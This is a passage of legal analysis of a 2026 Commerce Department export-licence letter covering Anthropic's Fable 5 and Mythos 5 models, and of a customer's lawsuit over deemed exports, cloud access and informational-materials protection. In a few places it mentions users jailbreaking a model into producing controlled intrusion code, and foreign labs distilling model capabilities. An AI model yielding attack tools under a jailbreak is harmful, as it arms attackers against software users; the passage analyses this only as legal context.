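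The letter has a much stronger legal basis when it is applied to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa who handles the weights at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and if the company gives her a copy to work on, it has transferred the entire model to her. This would be a deemed export to India. Anthropic could object that weights are closer to object code, since a machine runs them and no human can read them, but BIS put them in a technology category in the AI Diffusion Rule. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the weakness that worried the government. An Indian colleague who only types into an internal chat window never handles the weights, so is in the same legal position as the French lawyer.

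Finally, if a user abroad persuades the model to write a program on BIS's control list, such as certain tools for breaking into computers, Anthropic's server exports controlled software when it sends the program to the user. Whether that export needs a licence depends on the program and the destination, not on the June 12 letter. If the user were the French lawyer in New York, the source code would be a deemed export, but the compiled program would not.

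It is less clear who would be responsible for that export. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that if a hacker takes technology from a database, the hacker causes the release, not the unwitting owner. Anthropic could argue that someone who jailbreaks its model likewise causes the release. The comparison is imperfect because the model generates the material, whereas a database only stores it, and because a company that expects jailbreaks is not entirely unwitting.

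Legion's developers did not handle model weights, and nobody suggested that they were collecting controlled code. Commerce could apply export controls to them only by treating their use of the models as an export.

### BIS's advice on cloud software

For seventeen years BIS had told companies roughly the opposite. Answering a company's questions about grid and cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Under this advice, providers, including Anthropic, did not have to ask about their customers' nationality, and in June 2026 Anthropic had no way to check it.

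In 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT workers who can access customers' controlled data on its network, because the provider is not the exporter of that data (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). This does not help Anthropic with the engineer in San Francisco, since the weights belong to Anthropic, but it shows how far BIS had gone to spare cloud companies from having to sort people by nationality. When Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) surveyed the field, BIS was the only main US export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

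The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company described customers who use a full-featured application on the provider's server and never download it. BIS replied that the foreign user sends data to the cloud and gets processed data back, and that "there is no export of software". The company also asked about restricted encryption software, and about foreign government users outside a list of favoured countries. BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence even for those users, as long as the software stayed on a server in the United States. If a foreign ministry can use restricted encryption software this way without a licence, it is hard to see why a Canadian programmer needs one to use Fable 5.

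The government could distinguish the 2009 opinion fairly easily. It concerned customers who ran programs that the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic supplies the program, composes the answer and monitors use. In the same opinion, BIS warned that a provider does export if it transmits controlled software, or instructions that count as technology. The 2014 opinion is harder to distinguish, because there the provider did supply the program. Its weakness for Anthropic is BIS's statement that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS did not specify the technology, and may have meant manuals or the processed data that came back.

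All three opinions answered specific companies' questions about specific facts, and Latham & Watkins cautions that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules. Section 734.3(d) of the EAR also says that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. That provision helps Commerce little here, because the dispute is over whether anyone exported Fable 5, and everyone can accept that it is subject to the EAR. BIS had not disowned the opinions, and its *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three in August 2026, weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

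BIS took much the same position in a formal rule, which carries more weight than a letter to one company. In the explanation it published with its revised definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) wrote that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the regulation itself to say that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology. BIS answered that its intent was already clear.

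In the same document, BIS confirmed that the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions. It invited anyone who thought a later government action contradicted this to contact the agency to resolve the matter, and ten years later Legion, a cloud customer, made that complaint in court.

One exception, General Prohibition 10, bars servicing an item connected with a violation of the regulations. The other, section 744.6, restricts what Americans may do to help foreign weapons programmes, whether or not they export anything. In 2021 BIS extended it to American support for the military-intelligence services of the listed countries, in the same rule that created the military-intelligence controls. Commerce could therefore have stopped Anthropic from serving the GRU without calling the service an export. Lutnick did not cite section 744.6 in his letter, and it would not have barred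 Anthropic from serving Canadian developers writing legal software.

### Object code

Harvard Law Review also argues from how BIS treats object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though slowly and unreliably. BIS knows this and still doesn't count giving a foreign person in the United States a complete compiled program as a deemed export. A customer of a hosted model gets far less, because she never receives the program. It would be strange if a company needed no licence to give the French lawyer a copy of some software, but needed one to let her send questions to software on its server.

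The comparison works only inside the United States. BIS excluded object code from deemed exports, but a company that sends object code abroad has made an ordinary export. For Legion's developers in Canada, the argument has to rest on Anthropic having sent them no program of any kind.

### How Commerce could defend its reading

Loveless is right that export controls reach intangible things, but that does not mean Anthropic exported one. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* traces this reach to the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s, after which policymakers accepted that governments can control code. The same article notes that these rules concern the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is a service that people call continuously from anywhere.

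Some law firms assumed that using a model over the internet can be an export. Steptoe wrote that letting a foreigner in the United States use a controlled model is a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that deemed exports might occur even when a company's systems automatically forward a foreign employee's requests to the model. This is sensible advice for a cautious client, but neither firm explains which part of the definition covers access.

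Commerce could argue that the statute covers more than the regulations do. ECRA provides that exporting an item "includes" sending it abroad or releasing technology to a foreign person, so other acts might count too. The regulations define what an export "means", which confines the term to that definition. But BIS says that part 734 describes how far it has exercised its legal authority and doesn't define the limits of that authority. BIS might well be able to write a broader definition and apply it to hosted models. Until it does, a letter sent under the existing regulations can require licences only for what those regulations define as exports.

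A better textual argument comes from a provision on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. A software key is a code that lets a customer use a program, and under section 734.19(b) it needs the same authorization as the program. An Anthropic account credential also lets a customer use a program. The government could argue that if Fable 5 needs a licence to go to Canada, so does the credential that lets a Canadian use it.

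This argument would be serious if the provision stood alone, but BIS wrote the provision about "software license keys" and discusses them together with the initial export of the software. That suggests a customer who already has the program and needs a code to unlock or renew it. If every login were a software key, every foreign subscriber to restricted cloud software would need a licence, and the 2014 opinion would be wrong. The argument also fails for the French lawyer in New York. She could receive the compiled program without a deemed export, so giving her the key should require no more permission than giving her the program.

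#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein offers Commerce an argument that avoids the question of whether access to a model is an export. If an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks, the answer is itself technology. Anthropic has then clearly released it, because the user can see it. BIS's 2014 remark about a possible export of technology fits this theory, as does what officials apparently feared. Mayer Brown treats the theory as a possible narrow reading of the letter, under which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general.

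The theory justifies controlling some answers, but not requiring a licence for all of them, because a chronology of a contract dispute, for example, is not information needed for a cyberattack. To justify that requirement, Rozenshtein says, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so that only a complete ban would prevent the export of the dangerous ones.

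The EAR contain a model for such an argument, but it applies only to encryption software. Under section 734.17, a company exports certain encryption programs merely by making them available for transfer abroad online, unless it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers. Commerce could argue that Anthropic likewise made dangerous code available without adequate precautions. But BIS needed a special provision to treat availability as an export, and that provision concerns people who obtain the software. The listed precautions are also fairly light. For some products, the company checks whether the requesting computer has a foreign government's internet address, gives notice of the export rules, and has the recipient confirm that the software is not for a government user, but it does not have to establish anyone's citizenship.

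The letter's wording also fits the theory badly. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two named models and did not mention individual outputs. He also did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help develop, and without such an item nobody can tell which outputs are technology. Most of the outputs did not yet exist on 12 June. A foreign customer who might later ask for attack code has only potential access to technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

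#### Distillation

Commerce could also argue that users can eventually come to possess a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of prompts and trains another model on the answers, so that the new model acquires some of the old one's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, extract its models' capabilities in this way, so it would struggle to argue that remote use transfers nothing valuable.

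This is probably the best policy reason to treat access to a frontier model differently from access to accounting software. It also fits the letter's stated ground better than the jailbreak does, because Anthropic could not monitor a distilled copy running on a foreign army's own computers.

The distillation argument is weaker as an interpretation of "release". Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering, arguing that if object code does not become a release just because someone could laboriously recover the source code, a prompt should not become one just because someone could laboriously imitate the model. Commerce could respond that distillation is easier and more common than decompiling a large program, and that the object-code exclusion covers only transfers inside the United States anyway. Even so, distillation takes far more prompts than a few developers building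 a legal product would send. It also produces a new set of weights that behaves somewhat like the original, without revealing the original weights. A rule against distillation would target bulk querying by anyone. The June 12 letter applied to even a single question from a Canadian but left Americans in the United States free to send millions. It also did not cover Opus 4.8, which foreign laboratories could have continued to query.

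Commerce might also draw on sanctions law. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Those sanctions rest on IEEPA, which covers transactions and dealings in foreign-owned property as well as exports. The government can therefore restrict a hosted service when it has a statute and a rule that cover services. In 2009, BIS likewise told the cloud company that its service was outside the EAR but might still need a Treasury licence for some destinations or persons.

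### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to fill this gap. Since 2022, BIS had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere and use them over the internet. The House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let Commerce control a foreign person's "remote access" to an item through a network connection if the Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds "remote access" to ECRA provisions that now mention exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so its drafters evidently considered it a separate activity that those words did not cover.

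The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025, and the Senate sent both bills to its Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed the House bill there in August 2026, so Commerce did not have this power when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic or when Legion sued.

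Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote access. McCormick supports them. Latham & Watkins quote him as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI models on chips they reach remotely. But courts are usually wary of reading an old statute in light of a bill Congress has not enacted, since members may support a bill either to remove doubt or to change the law. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said that the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud computing, and a government lawyer could quote him to argue that it already did. The sponsors were also talking about chips, although the House's text covers any item within ECRA's jurisdiction and would presumably include a model.

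Under the bill, Commerce could regulate Legion's developer in Canada and the French lawyer in New York, because both are foreign persons using the model through a network. It could not regulate the American in Toronto, because the bill covers only access by foreign persons, but on Commerce's reading of existing law he needed a licence. In the June 12 letter, Lutnick therefore claimed more power over hosted models, in this respect, than the House had voted to give him.

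The bill would not have affected customers by itself, either. Latham & Watkins explain that BIS would first have to issue regulations setting out which items need a licence for remote access and how it would judge applications. The House also required Commerce to keep congressional committees informed about any planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely economic effect.

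### Whether the letter restricted hosted access at all

Lutnick required a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models. If those words have their EAR meanings, and using a hosted model is none of these things, the requirement did not apply to hosted use. Phillips-Robins (2026) doubted for this reason that the letter restricted chatbot access at all, writing in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, "There's no 'export' here to restrict." On his reading, Anthropic could have complied by keeping foreign employees away from the weights and sending no copies abroad, while leaving both models running for every customer.

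Commerce, however, clearly treated access to a model as an export. In the letter of 26 June that eased the restrictions, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place to let trusted partners "access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", as Reddie quotes it. He then wrote, in the passage Axios published, that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" that model to those partners and their foreign employees. This second letter is good evidence of what the first was meant to do, but a Secretary cannot widen the regulatory definition of an export by using the word loosely in private correspondence.

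Phillips-Robins has the better reading of the regulations. Commerce's best arguments, about dangerous answers and distillation, support controls on particular outputs or patterns of use, and Lutnick wrote neither kind of control into the letter. But Phillips-Robins's reading was awkward for Legion. If the letter never covered hosted access, Anthropic had cut Legion off over a requirement that did not apply, and the government could say that Anthropic had misread its obligations. Legion would have had to answer that Commerce intended the broader meaning and had threatened to prosecute on it. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, so it had strong reasons not to test the narrower reading.

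## Whether the model or its answers are protected information

In paragraphs 80 to 84 of its complaint, Legion argued that even if answering a prompt from Toronto counts as an export, Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", whose export Congress has largely barred the government from controlling. Harvard Law Review cites those paragraphs in a footnote and treats the point as arguable, but does not develop it.

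The phrase comes from the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988. US officials had been seizing magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had limited how Americans could pay for such material from Cuba. In 1994, Congress widened the amendment to cover newer media such as CD-ROMs.

Under the current text, the President may not use IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of any information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and news wire feeds, and it states that the list is not exhaustive. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania traced the provision's history and quoted the 1994 conference report, in which legislators wrote that no embargo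 may restrict information that the First Amendment protects.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. ECRA gives Commerce no power over exports that the Berman Amendment protects.
2. Fable 5, or at least the text and code it produces, is information or informational material.
3. The June 12 letter regulated the import or export of that information, at least indirectly.
4. None of the amendment's exceptions applies.
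5. Commerce therefore had no power to impose the requirement.

### An IEEPA limit on an ECRA letter

Lutnick cited ECRA, not IEEPA, so the government would begin by calling the Berman Amendment irrelevant. Harvard Law Review seems to agree, describing the amendment as a limit in IEEPA that the EAR lack. But Legion's first step looks sound, because ECRA contains the same limit, both in section 4817 and in a general provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4813(b), that applies it to any item Commerce controls under the act. The general provision matters because the military-intelligence rule, Lutnick's other authority, has no exemption of its own for informational materials.

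The exceptions are harder for Legion. The amendment does not protect exports that the government "otherwise" controls under certain sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor. The Treasury, which administers most sanctions, repeats this exception in *Information or informational materials*, its definition in the Code of Federal Regulations. Its version of the exception covers items that were under those controls in April 1994 and items that "thereafter become" controlled. The government could argue that Fable 5 became controlled on 12 June.

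Congress repealed those sections of the 1979 act when it passed ECRA in 2018, so on a literal reading nothing is controlled under them any more. A judge might well reject that reading, because Congress meant to replace the old controls, not to lift them from sensitive technical data. Even so, the government would be using the letter to remove a limit on its power to send the letter. If every ECRA control removed the protection, writing the protection into ECRA would have achieved nothing. It makes more sense to confine the exception to things the government already controls by other means, such as technical data on BIS's list. On that reading, a chronology of a contract dispute is protected, but a program for breaking into computers that appears on the list is not.

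The amendment also does not protect material covered by the espionage laws. The government argued in 2020 that this exception applied to TikTok, but the judge found it implausible that users' films and photographs were defence secrets. A bug that Fable 5 finds in commercial software is not obviously a defence secret either.

### The TikTok rulings

The TikTok cases are the closest precedents. In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to order action against TikTok, saying its Chinese owner could pass Americans' data to Beijing and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then prohibited the services that kept the app running in the United States, first app store distribution, then internet hosting.

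Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Legion later sued, blocked the app-store ban in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), hours before it was due to take effect. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the whole list of prohibitions in *Marland*, a case brought by three people who made their living from TikTok videos. Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions in December, in a second opinion also titled *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). All three were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win, and none binds the judge in another case.

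The government had argued that it was prohibiting only deals between businesses, not videos. Nichols answered that shutting down the app regulated the videos indirectly, which the amendment also forbids. He called TikTok a "medium of transmission" that exists mainly to share protected material. Beetlestone found the videos "expressive and informative" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban*, 2021) and concluded that the prohibitions were "at minimum, an indirect regulation" of informational materials (ASIL Insights, 2021).

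The two judges used different tests, and the difference would matter to Legion. Beetlestone asked what effect the prohibitions would have. They would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with some 600 million users abroad, an effect she thought "in no way tangential". Legion would do well under this test because the letter barred every foreign user from receiving any answer from Fable 5, harmless or not. Those users could turn to other models, but TikTok's users won even though they too could have posted elsewhere.

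In December, Nichols interpreted the law to mean that a rule "indirectly" regulates information only if controlling information is one of its goals. He looked for the rule's goals in the documents the government had relied on. He took this approach from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington that does bind the judge in Legion's case. A businessman who imported political posters had argued that a restriction on travel to Cuba interfered with his trade. The court ruled against him because the restriction was meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and its connection with posters was too remote.

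In TikTok's case, Commerce's memorandum stated the goals, which were to stop the export of data, defined to include text, images, video and audio, and the import of propaganda. Lutnick's letter cites only the risk that two models would reach foreign military intelligence. The government could therefore argue that it was controlling a dangerous capability and that any effect on legal drafts was incidental.

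In an example from Nichols that helps test this defence, the government might lawfully shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but not to stop the news. Officials who feared that Fable 5 would write attack code would compare the code to the drugs. But the code is also text that the model sends to a customer, and customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. The aim of keeping foreigners from using the model is therefore difficult to separate from the aim of keeping its answers from them.

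The internal evaluation that Kessler mentioned to Congress could decide this point. If it describes dangerous outputs, it strengthens the government's security case but also shows that the order targeted information.

The comparison with TikTok fails on a more basic question, which is whether a machine's output counts as informational materials. Neither judge had to decide that, because TikTok carried videos that people had made, and by December the government no longer disputed that those videos were informational materials.

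### Information, or a service that makes it

Model weights are information in the everyday sense, since they are numbers in a file, but the claim that they are legally protected information is the weakest version of Legion's argument. *Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials*, a guide to sanctions law, notes that IEEPA's text doesn't limit what counts as information, but that the Treasury has excluded whole categories. In its Iran sanctions, for example, the Treasury does not extend the exemption to exports of software that is subject to the EAR. A government lawyer could also argue that a model is a tool for producing information, like a printing press, and not information itself. Legion did not need to win this point, because it had never asked for the weights.

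The model's answers are a better candidate for protected information than the model itself. Technical content can qualify, since the Treasury's sanctions office treated an antibody's amino-acid sequence as exempt information in *Case No. CU-2012-295565-1*. A motion or a mediation brief is closer to the publications Congress listed than an amino-acid sequence is.

Computer code is less certain to count as protected information. A Justice Department definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Information or informational materials*, limits that term to "expressive material". The definition belongs to a different set of rules and would not bind a court here, but the government could argue for the same limit. Legion's Canadian employees were software developers, so much of what they received from Fable 5 would have been code meant mainly to make a program run.

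The government would also argue that Anthropic sells a service rather than information. That objection is difficult to make because the statute's list includes news wire feeds. TikTok's lawyers quoted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines a newswire as "a service which transmits up-to-the-minute news", and Judge Nichols accepted the comparison with TikTok. Unlike TikTok, which only passes videos along, Fable 5 composes its answers, but news agencies also write their own stories. So a supplier isn't disqualified because it provides a service or produces the content.

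A Fable 5 answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, which is a problem for Legion. The Treasury sanctions rule that the government cited against TikTok does not protect materials "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, or services that help create information. Writing a document to order for a foreign customer seems to fall within both exclusions. Nichols avoided this problem in September 2020 by observing that TikTok users can film a video on their phones before they open the app. Legion could make a similar argument only about the documents its customers uploaded.

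By December, Nichols was more critical. He wrote that the Treasury's rule "parrots rather than interprets" the statute and wrongly lets the government control information by regulating the services around it. He still thought many restrictions on services such as marketing would be lawful.

Legion could add that the statute doesn't specify when information must come into existence. A newspaper that subscribes to a wire service in January is paying for stories about events in March. And if the relevant transaction is sending an answer rather than selling a subscription, the text already exists when it leaves the server. The government's best reply is that a wire service sends the same story to all its subscribers, while Fable 5 generates each answer for the user who requested it.

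That reply could contradict Commerce's defense of the letter. Commerce might need to argue that future answers are already "technology" that Anthropic releases by giving people access, and it could hardly also argue that those answers are too unformed to be information.

The amendment protects only imports and exports. A Canadian developer's prompt enters the United States and the answer leaves it, so both qualify. To restrict the French lawyer's use in New York, Commerce would have to treat the answer she receives as an export to France, in which case the amendment should cover it as an export too.

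In September 2020, the government warned that a broad reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" that hostile states could exploit. Nichols saw "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. The warning is more persuasive for a model that can write attack code than for dance videos, though less so if the protection excludes code that BIS already controls.

Legion had a respectable argument that the model's answers were protected information, but a poor one that the model itself was. Winning on the answers alone would have removed the legal bar to ordinary use by its staff in Canada, while leaving Commerce free to control the weights.

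### Whether Fable 5 was "published"

Harvard Law Review suggests an argument that accounts of Legion's complaint do not mention. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes "published" software and technology from the regulations. Unlike Legion's objections, this argument would defeat the letter even if using a model is an export and the Berman Amendment does not apply.

Unclassified software or technology must be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" to count as published. The regulation's examples include library collections, websites open to everyone, and subscriptions that anyone may buy. The subscription example seems to fit Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which was restricted.

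Fable 5 was on sale to the public, but the software itself was not published. Unlike a journal subscriber, who receives the journal, a Fable 5 subscriber receives no copy of the software and so cannot pass it on. This is a nearly complete restriction on further dissemination. Anthropic's safeguards further weaken the claim that the software was published, because they existed to withhold part of what the model could do.

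The odd result is that a developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download can usually claim the exclusion, but one that keeps them on its own servers and watches for misuse cannot. BIS left published weights uncontrolled in the AI Diffusion Rule. Section 734.7 dates from a time when information was shared through journals and downloads, and the usual reason for leaving something uncontrolled was that foreigners could already get it.

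The exclusion is more useful for the answers. If Commerce defended the letter by arguing that some answers are controlled technology, Anthropic could reply that much of what a model writes is already in textbooks, manuals and public databases of software flaws. This argument would cover the known vulnerabilities that Anthropic said it saw in the jailbreak demonstration, but not a flaw that nobody had found.

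### The First Amendment

Harvard Law Review traces both the Berman Amendment and section 734.7 to First Amendment values of free access to information. Legion does not seem to have brought a constitutional claim, since MLex's summary of the complaint mentions only the three statutes. The omission may have been tactical. In 2020, both judges ruled for TikTok and its users without deciding their free-speech claims, though Nichols wrote that TikTok had raised "serious questions" on the constitutional issues.

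*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) covered those questions in detail nine months before the letter. Mark and Scher think the government should restrict dangerous models, and they wrote the paper to help legislators design licensing rules that would survive a lawsuit.

They expect courts to treat a model's weights and its outputs differently. Their main precedent on weights is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. A federal appeals court found that his source code was speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but did not extend that reasoning to object code. The ruling is not binding, but weights resemble object code because people do not use them to express ideas to each other. An order confined to weights would therefore raise few free-speech problems.

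Mark and Scher expect more protection for outputs. They doubt that a model has speech rights, but they argue that a person who writes with one is still speaking, even if the model is unpredictable. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, so readers can have rights even when the author has none.

The people the letter targeted directly tended to have the weakest claims. The Constitution gives little or no protection to foreigners abroad, including Legion's developers in Canada. The French lawyer in New York could invoke the First Amendment because she was in the United States. Legion's American staff could too, but the letter did not bar Anthropic from serving them in the United States. Legion's best claim would have been on its own behalf, as an American company that lost access to a tool it and its employees used to write together.

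If the First Amendment does apply, requiring a licence for access to a model is an administrative prior restraint, meaning that people need official permission before they can speak. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect in such a scheme: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The June 12 letter set no standard for approval, and the presumption of refusal put the burden on the applicant. It was also unclear whether a court could review a refusal.

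The government can argue that these requirements don't apply because it was regulating what software does, not what anyone says. Courts have often accepted this argument. In 2008, a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, who had argued that code is speech. Content-neutral rules need only a substantial connection to an important government interest, and those that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech do not need the four safeguards. The letter looks neutral because it covered every answer, whatever its subject, but the reported reason for it was less neutral, since officials were worried about one kind of content.

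If a court examined that reason, the government would have to show that the letter was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security would almost certainly count as one. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training terrorist groups, even in law and peaceful negotiation, without proof that an attack was imminent. In January 2025, it also upheld an act that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. In both cases, though, Congress had passed a statute aimed at the particular danger.

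The government would struggle to show that the letter was properly tailored, because it blocked many harmless requests and left many dangerous ones unblocked. Even the more lenient test forbids restrictions substantially broader than the government's purpose requires. A filter on dangerous requests, or a ban limited to the countries in the military-intelligence rule, would have restricted far less speech.

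## Whether a court may review an export order

Legion could have lost even if it was right about ECRA and about informational materials, because Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review. A company like Legion is left with a few narrow claims, and judges tend to defer more to the government on those claims when it invokes national security.

### What ordinary review would have offered

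Under the APA, courts must set aside an agency's action if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. On the question of authority, the judge would have decided independently what the law meant, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts applying the APA may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. Judges still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, and the definition of an export that matters most here is in Commerce's regulations. But Commerce would have had trouble winning that deference for a reading that contradicted seventeen years of BIS advice on cloud software.

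The APA also requires an agency to give reasons for its decisions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the test in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her 27 August ruling on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It must also give its real reason and show the court the record behind its decision. The Pentagon's rationale was essentially a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

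Legion's complaint that Commerce had singled out Anthropic was an argument of this kind, as was the suspicion that officials cited foreign military intelligence as a pretext when they were actually worried about jailbreaks. Commerce would have had to produce the evaluation that Kessler described to Congress. Without it, the government would have struggled to defend a letter that repeated a legal standard and gave no facts.

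A court that finds an action unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally vacates it, which cancels it for everyone. If a court had vacated the export order, Anthropic could have served all its foreign customers again, whether or not they had sued.

### The exemption in ECRA

Section 4821(a) of title 50, part of ECRA, exempts functions exercised under the act from several APA provisions. These include sections 701 to 706, the APA's entire chapter on judicial review, and section 553, which requires agencies to propose rules and take comments. Under section 559, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, a later statute can displace the review chapter only if it does so explicitly. ECRA does so by citing the sections by number.

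Legion's APA claim would therefore almost certainly have failed, along with its arguments about unequal treatment and pretext. Its claim that Commerce exceeded ECRA could have continued only as an ultra vires claim, which is much harder to win. The IEEPA claim had the same problem because Lutnick acted under ECRA. In the TikTok cases of 2020, both judges could apply the APA because Commerce was acting under IEEPA, which has no exemption from the APA like ECRA's. Legion could still have relied on ECRA's own protection for informational materials, but only through an ultra vires claim.

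Legion might have replied that if ECRA does not authorize a letter, sending it is not a function exercised "under" ECRA. Lawfare relied on similar words in one of the supply-chain laws, "under such authority", to argue that a bar on court review did not keep Anthropic out of court. Applied to ECRA, that argument would reach too far, because any plaintiff who alleged that Commerce had exceeded its powers could bring an ordinary APA claim. The exemption would then do little for the government in the cases where it most needs it.

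The exemption also limits what a plaintiff can ask for. Courts get their power to vacate an order from the APA, which tells them to set aside unlawful agency action. Without that power, Legion would have needed an injunction against officials, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that an injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief. A judge might have barred officials from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion but left the licence requirement in force for every other foreign user.

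A smaller problem was whom to sue. Section 702 of the APA waives the government's immunity from suits that seek something other than money, but ECRA's exemption covers that section too. Plaintiffs traditionally get around the immunity by suing the official who acted unlawfully. Unless its complaint also named officials, Legion would probably have had to add Lutnick as a defendant, which is easy enough early in a case.

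### What an ultra vires claim requires

Judges stopped officials from exceeding their powers long before Congress passed the APA, and they can still do so where the APA does not apply. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court kept that power very narrow. Texas and a landowning company opposed a federal licence to store spent nuclear fuel in the west of the state. The Court held that they could not use the ordinary review statute because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. They had also argued that the commission acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers.

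Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, rejected that argument as well. To win, a plaintiff must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its delegated powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. Showing that the agency misread the law is not enough. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way to seek judicial review, or has barred all other forms of review. Kavanaugh compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

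Legion could probably have shown that it had no other route to judicial review, since ECRA doesn't give an exporter's customer one and exempts Commerce from the APA without forbidding all review. Legion would have had more difficulty identifying a specific prohibition that the order violated.

Other companies have failed at this point when challenging BIS. BIS alleged that FedEx had committed 53 violations by shipping restricted items to France and Pakistan without licences, and in 2018 the company agreed to pay $500,000 and audit its export controls. The next year it sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arguing that the regulations denied it due process and exceeded ECRA. It objected that BIS held carriers liable for illegal exports they did not know they were carrying. The court dismissed the case in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). In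 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the district court, agreed that this strict liability did not violate any clear command in the statute.

Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, lost in the same appeals court that month. BIS had put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on that list. The company argued that ECRA gave BIS no power to list anyone for human-rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit treated APA review as unavailable and found no clear violation of ECRA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that opinion, and four years later he wrote the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic.

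### Applying the test to the June 12 letter

Legion's two best objections on the merits do not fit neatly into the ultra vires test. The first was that answering a prompt does not export a model. The second was that no agencies appeared to have identified frontier models as an emerging technology before Lutnick used section 4817.

The objection about exports rests mainly on regulations and BIS's own advice. ECRA itself does not expressly forbid Commerce to control hosted services. Legion could have cited the principle that courts expect agencies to follow their own regulations. But breaking a regulation is not the same as breaking a statute, and after the nuclear waste case a judge might well have rejected the objection for that reason. The objection that section 744.22 allows licence requirements only for "specific" exports has the same weakness. Legion would have done better to argue that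 Congress gave Commerce power only over exports and related transfers, so an order about anything else lies wholly outside its powers. That argument would satisfy the first half of Kavanaugh's test but not the second.

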